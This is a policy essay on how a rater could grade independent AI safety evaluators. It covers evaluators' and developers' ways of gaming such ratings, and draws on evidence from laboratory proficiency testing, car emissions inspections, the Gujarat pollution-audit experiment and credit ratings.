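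The law now requires laboratories to treat test samples like patients' samples and never to send them to another laboratory, according to the text reproduced by CDC (2013), the American public health agency. Some laboratories have sent them anyway; in one case published by HHS, the US health department, a director told an inspector that the laboratory had been sending out all its test samples for certain tests since 2018. Under the ruling, a laboratory breaks the rule if it knowingly sends a sample away, even if it didn't mean to break the law.

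A laboratory that intentionally sent a test sample elsewhere used to lose its certificate automatically, and its owner and operator were barred from owning or operating a laboratory for two years. In 2012 Ohio State University's medical centre faced losing its laboratory licence after reporting its own accidental breach, according to The Dark Report (2012), a trade newsletter. Punishing laboratories that report their own mistakes discourages honesty. Laboratories could also easily break the rule by accident, because they must not send a test sample away for confirmation even if they routinely do so with certain patients' samples.

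Congress allowed lighter penalties that December. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing (PT) Referral Categories* (2017) describes three levels of penalty. A laboratory that reports another's results as its own, or that breaks the rule repeatedly, loses its certificate for at least a year. One that gets another laboratory's results before the deadline but reports its own faces a suspension or restriction, a fine and compulsory training. If the other laboratory's results arrive after the deadline, the penalty is normally a fine and training. A laboratory that receives another's test sample must also report it, so a laboratory that cheats needs the other to break the rules too.

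A rater could adopt similar rules for planted-flaw tests, disqualifying evaluators that copy and penalizing carelessness less severely. It shouldn't ban all outside help, since many evaluators use subcontractors on real jobs. An evaluator could name its usual subcontractors before the test and use only those. Evaluators should also remain free to collaborate on real work. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) tells laboratories that they can check their accuracy by splitting a patient's sample with another laboratory, but never a proficiency-testing sample.

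### What disguised tests cost

Disguised tests make both special treatment and copying difficult, but they are expensive. Peterson and Gaensslen sent ten disguised cases, with fictional crimes, to DNA laboratories. One laboratory recognised its case as a test, and two cases were never finished. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a disguised test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an open one, and that sending one to each of about 150 laboratories would cost between $220,000 and $1.5 million. The advisory panel recommended putting off a national programme, partly because of the cost.

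A single organisation can run blind tests more easily. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its own staff with fake cases in six departments, including firearms and toxicology, in addition to the open tests it takes every year. The centre first studied how real evidence arrives so that its fake cases would look the same.

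Disguising a test as a real job is harder in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A police force can invent a burglary, but no evaluator would believe in a frontier developer it had never heard of. The rater would need a real developer to submit the flawed model and its staff to keep the secret. The deception is easier with ordinary business software, which has thousands of possible clients. In either case, evaluators should agree beforehand that some future job may be a test, as the DNA laboratories did.

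The rater also has to change the flaws regularly, or evaluators will learn what to look for. Changing them makes it harder to compare results from year to year. The rater could reuse a few models from earlier years and check whether scores on those rise much faster than scores on the new ones. If they do, the old flaws have probably leaked.

### Traded feedback

Evaluators can trade favours for good reviews. An evaluator might invite an academic to co-write a paper just before the rater asks that academic for feedback, or agree with a rival that each will praise the other's methods. It could also soften the wording of a finding before the developer fills in its feedback form.

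Giving feedback less weight reduces the reward for trading favors. If an evaluator raises its feedback score from 55 to 95, its total rises by ten points when feedback counts for a quarter of the grade, but by only four when it counts for a tenth. The rater can also compare drafts with final reports and look for pairs of reviewers who rate each other much more highly than anyone else does. Neither check proves a trade, since a draft may have been wrong and two experts may honestly admire each other's work. The rater should therefore get another opinion when it finds such patterns. That takes time, and giving feedback less weight also reduces the effect of honest complaints.

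### How much should evaluators know about the scoring?

Secret criteria are harder to game. But an evaluator that doesn't know what the rater values can't improve or make a serious appeal, and outsiders can't tell whether the rater treats all evaluators alike. Confidential information can also leak, as it did to KPMG.

Keeping grades private would reduce gaming, but probably also the benefits. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post, concludes that report cards improve quality only when they are public, but that surgeons also start selecting patients when report cards are public. The post draws on Dranove and colleagues and one other study.

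A rater can avoid much of this dilemma by publishing the rules and keeping the specific questions secret, as exam boards do. Random checks work well because an evaluator who knows that the rater will trace 20 claims at random still can't predict which 20.

| Part of the rating | When evaluators should learn it |
|---|---|
| Criteria, weights and penalties | Before they start work |
| Which claims and tests the rater will check | After they hand in their results |
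| Which jobs were disguised tests | After the rater has graded them |
| What the planted flaws were | After the rater stops using those models |

Each time the rater explains its planted flaws, it has to build new ones. But if it never explains them, evaluators can't learn from their mistakes or challenge the answer key. A rater with a small budget could explain half the flaws each year and reuse the rest.

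### Could ratings make all evaluators work the same way?

Evaluators will tend to copy whatever earns the best grades. Each may improve as a result, while the field gets worse at finding flaws.

Suppose two evaluators use different methods and each independently finds 60% of a system's flaws. Together they find 84%. If both then switch to the rater's favourite method, which finds 70%, and they find exactly the same flaws, both get better grades, but together they find only 70%. Real evaluators are neither completely independent nor identical, so the loss would be smaller. If only one evaluator examines each system, that evaluator finds more flaws after the switch, but the same 30% will go unnoticed at every developer, and attackers need to find only one of them.

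The rater can protect variety by grading results more heavily than methods, and by asking evaluators to justify an unusual method instead of marking them down for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard audit process in which auditors still choose their own methods and measures. Allowing varied methods makes grading slower, because the grader has to understand each one, and makes grades harder to compare.

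When several evaluators test the same system, the rater can also give extra credit for real flaws that only one of them found. An evaluator might then neglect common flaws to hunt for rare ones, so the extra credit should count only if the evaluator finds a reasonable share of the common ones. The rater should track which methods evaluators use. If nearly all of them start using the same tests, then for the next round the rater can plant some flaws that those tests can't detect.

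## Can developers bend the ratings by choosing and paying evaluators?

A rater can grade every evaluator honestly and still publish misleading grades, because developers decide who gets the work and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A developer that finds an evaluator too strict can therefore damage that evaluator's rating without contacting the rater.

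### How a developer can change a rating

The simplest way for a developer to bend the ratings is evaluator shopping, which means hiring the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. This also hurts strict evaluators that lose the work. If a strict evaluator gets two jobs a year and a lenient one gets 12, the rater may have to label the strict one "not enough evidence", and buyers may then avoid it.

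Alternatively, the developer can hire the strict evaluator but give it so little access that it finds fewer flaws than a lenient evaluator with full access would. The lenient evaluator will then look better unless the rater adjusts for access.

Developers can also restrict publication. If an evaluator finds material deficiencies in four of its ten jobs and the developers block those four reports, outsiders see only six clean reports. Hostile feedback from developers can lower the evaluator's grade further.

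The promise of future work is harder to detect, because nobody has to say anything. Suppose a client pays $500,000 a year, and the evaluator thinks a critical report would cut its chance of getting next year's job from 90% to 60%. Honesty then costs it $150,000 in expected fees. If the rater re-checks some jobs and always spots a softened finding, an evaluator that cares only about money will be honest if:

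chance of a re-check × penalty > expected fees lost by being honest

With a 20% chance of a re-check, the penalty has to exceed $750,000, which could bankrupt a small evaluator. If the client has no say in who gets next year's job, an evaluator loses no money by being honest, so even a small penalty is enough. Many evaluators care about much more than money, but the ones that please clients will tend to win more work.

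### When does a public rating make shopping worse?

Developers can use published grades to avoid strict evaluators. Of the two hypothetical evaluators introduced at the start, one finds 90% of flaws and the other 30%. If a developer with a flawed system can't tell them apart and picks at random, it has a 60% chance of getting caught. With ratings, it can pick the careless one and cut that chance to 30%. So if the law accepts any licensed evaluator and buyers don't ask who did the work, publishing grades could make flawed systems less likely to be caught.

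Ratings help when a clean report from a highly rated evaluator is worth more than one from a low-rated evaluator. The developer with the flawed system has a 10% chance of a clean report from the careful evaluator and a 70% chance from the careless one, so it will still choose the careless one unless the careful one's clean report is worth more than seven times as much. But a developer with a sound system can get a clean report from either, so it will choose the careful one if the report's extra value covers the difference in fees. That would leave the careless evaluator mostly with clients whose systems are flawed, and buyers who noticed this would stop trusting its reports.

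(Developers often don't know whether their systems have serious flaws, so real markets won't sort themselves this neatly.)

The premium has to come from somebody who loses money or authority when a report is wrong. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that insurers could charge less for systems that have had a credible outside assessment. They admit that this is difficult because AI could cause losses around the world at once, and they think it would need clear liability laws. Until insurers or large buyers care about grades, a regulator could create demand for them by requiring a minimum grade.

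### Competition and car inspections

New York's car inspections are an example of a market where customers want leniency and nobody rewards strictness. The state licenses private garages and other businesses to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution from cars that should have failed mostly harms other people.

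In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. A station's pass rate was a little under 0.1 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the cars' make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that roughly one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed. The first nearby competitor had about three times as much effect.

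Leniency is the most likely reason that stations with more neighbouring stations passed more cars. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police, didn't pass more cars when they had more neighbours. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, which the rules made easier to pass by erasing their stored fault codes. Stations also had a reason to be lenient, since drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

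New stations responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established stations did. New stations with no competitor nearby were stricter than average, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The study has two main weaknesses: stations choose their own locations, and Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates because nobody retested the cars. Competition also explains only part of the problem. The researchers cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that 20–50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently, far more than a few extra competitors could explain.

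AI needs more evaluators, so keeping newcomers out to limit competition would do more harm than good. A rater could instead re-check newcomers' work more often in their first year or two, when they most need clients.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have needed an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution in its waste water and chimneys, and reports to the state regulator.

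The scheme already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate that they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports. They also couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet the average audit was priced at about 24,000 rupees, while doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

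For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories for two years. They randomly assigned about half the factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

| Change | How it worked | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
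| Assignment | Researchers assigned auditors to factories at random | None |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | None, though extra income alone can't explain the results |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks | Weak: recently re-checked auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules |
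| Accuracy bonus (second year only) | The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and other particles. Nearly three-quarters of all their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same factories, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

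The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors. It was also incomplete, because 39% of particle readings at these factories still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

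About six months after the last audit, factories under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the other factories, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The biggest polluters cleaned up the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit. More honest AI evaluations may likewise change little unless somebody acts on bad results.

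Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they say these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which parts of the reform mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every factory under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test each alone. The best clue is that when the accuracy bonus started, reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend at other factories. But something else could have changed at the same time, and auditors had already become more truthful in the first year, before the bonus began.

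The parts of the reform probably also depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, auditors could pocket the higher pay or pass some of it back to the client. If auditors were assigned but not paid a fair fee, they could not afford the tests. An AI scheme that copied only the common fund would therefore rely on a part of the reform that nobody has tested by itself.

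The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The colleges could cheaply repeat a pollution reading using the same standard method and check it against a legal limit. Repeating an AI evaluation costs much more, and the two evaluators may disagree about what counts as a flaw. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, some of which were apparently inventing data, while there is no similar evidence that frontier AI evaluators do this. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, but we can't use it to predict with much confidence how much similar reforms would improve AI evaluations.

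### Did a good reputation pay?

Some of Gujarat's auditors were fairly accurate even under the old rules, although the market rewarded leniency. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 auditors' readings with independent ones. Fifteen auditors appeared to understate pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, while the most accurate showed no clear bias. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad, so in effect it already had a private, informal rating.

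That reputation seems to have had some value. A factory whose auditor was at the 75th percentile for accuracy faced about 22% fewer costly penalties than one whose auditor was at the 25th. The most likely explanation is that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to show the regulator they had little to hide, much as sound developers might choose a careful evaluator. But the pattern was similar where researchers had assigned the auditors, so the regulator may have been more lenient with any factory that a trusted auditor had visited. More accurate auditors also appeared to earn about 12% more per audit, though with only 17 auditors the difference could easily be due to chance.

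A rating would make such reputations visible to everyone, which could help good evaluators survive. But informal reputations in Gujarat didn't make reporting honest across the whole market, because most factories preferred a cheap, lenient report.

### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators?

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. The leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10 million to $50 million based on 2025 figures. Ten million dollars would pay for 16 to 33 limited audits, or at most ten moderate ones, at the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate for their assurance levels.

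An independent non-profit would run the fund, but the first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. If contributions stayed voluntary, developers could jointly threaten to cut them after a year of harsh reports. A compulsory fee, like the one that pays for inspections of American financial auditors, would be safer. The fund should also pay enough for the work it orders, since Gujarat's low-priced audits left little money for measurement.

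The rater could assign evaluators itself, by drawing lots among those qualified for the job. This would end most shopping for lenient evaluators and make the ratings fairer, because evaluators would no longer have systematically different clients. But the rater might hesitate to give a bad grade to an evaluator it keeps sending to developers, so separate staff should handle assignments and ratings.

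Developers will want to veto some evaluators. If each can reject one of four without giving a reason, they may all reject the strictest, which would then get no work. The rater should therefore accept only specific objections, such as a conflict of interest, and publish how many each developer makes.

Where the law lets developers choose their evaluators, as the draft federal licensing scheme does, the rater could let them keep choosing but assign a second evaluator to one in five evaluations. Developers could still look for lenient evaluators, but evaluators would take a greater risk by writing lenient reports.

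Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A standard contract could set the minimum time and access, let the developer correct factual errors, and give it no say over the conclusions. That would prevent evaluators from competing by accepting worse terms, but a developer could still hire a less curious evaluator.

A limit on the share of revenue from one client would be hard for specialist evaluators to meet because frontier AI has very few clients. An evaluator that works only for six developers must get at least a sixth of its revenue, about 17%, from one of them, so it could never meet a limit of 15%. Such a limit would favour big accounting firms, which have thousands of other clients. But size doesn't guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it ignored wrongdoing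 at Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees. The limit should therefore count consulting income and apply to the team doing the work as well as the whole firm. For small specialists, a common fund would probably work better.

Cooling-off periods are meant for people who move between evaluators and developers. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it, and a recruit from a developer may still own shares they can't yet sell. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. But the field has only a few hundred specialists, so a year's ban on all evaluation work would sideline people who are hard to replace. Barring recruits only from assessments of their former employer would remove the most obvious conflict and still let them work on other developers' systems. Evaluators could also require staff to disclose job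 talks with a client, then move those staff off that client's work.

### What could developers object to?

A developer could reasonably object to giving its most sensitive secrets to an evaluator it didn't choose, since an evaluator with poor security might leak a model's internals or details of how to break its safeguards. But security can be a condition for entering the draw, and companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the evaluator's team see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. Koivula and Tlaie add encrypted analysis and secure test environments. These methods reduce the risk, but each additional evaluator could still leak secrets, so the rater shouldn't change evaluators more often than it needs to.

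A better objection to random assignment is that the evaluator may know little about the developer's systems and spend its first weeks learning what the previous one already knew. Choosing randomly among only specialists in the relevant risk solves part of this. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors have to learn a client's books, and longer assignments would also suit AI evaluators that examine a developer's records. A three-year assignment that the developer can't end early would let an evaluator learn the systems without having to please the developer to keep the job. The evaluator might still grow too friendly with the developer's staff, so a different evaluator should re-check some of its work.

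Developers may also object to the cost. Gujarat's fund paid nearly twice the usual price for an audit, and fully repeating one AI evaluation in five as a check would add roughly a fifth to the total bill. Repeating only the most important tests would be cheaper. The largest developers can easily afford to contribute 0.05% of their capital spending. A small developer could struggle to pay even for a limited audit, so its fee should depend on its size.

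### Can competition lower the rater's standards too?

Evaluators may shop for a certificate as developers shop for an evaluator. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) point out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that several organisations have begun training and certifying AI auditors. They expect more to follow, and warn that these bodies may compete by making certificates cheaper and faster to get, at the expense of quality. They don't offer evidence that this has happened.

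Evidence from credit ratings makes it plausible, however, that developers could bend the ratings by choosing and paying evaluators. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. A rater that depends on fees from the evaluators it grades would have a similar conflict of interest.

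Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and certification, which would limit how far standards could fall, but raters could still be lenient above that minimum. Giving one rater a monopoly would stop evaluators from shopping for a lenient one, but nobody would be able to expose its mistakes. Several raters could work well if evaluators neither paid them nor controlled which grades the raters published. The raters could also grade some of the same files each year and explain any large differences.

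### The allegations against Delve

A company that sells compliance software can also influence who audits its customers. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS Research, March 2026) summarises an anonymous whistleblower's allegations that one such start-up, Delve, fabricated evidence of compliance and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The allegations concern SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which cover a company's information security, not the safety of its AI models.

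Delve denied this. It said that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the whistleblower called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve later parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, and that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split. The split doesn't show whether the accusations are true, and in May Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described them as allegations.

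Whatever the truth about Delve, a middleman that sends an evaluator most of its clients has as much power over that evaluator as one very large client would. The rater should ask evaluators who referred each client and whether anyone paid for the referral, and any limit on revenue from one client should treat all clients from the same referrer as one. The rater could also compare an evaluator's reports on different clients, and ask for the files if long passages about supposedly separate tests are identical.
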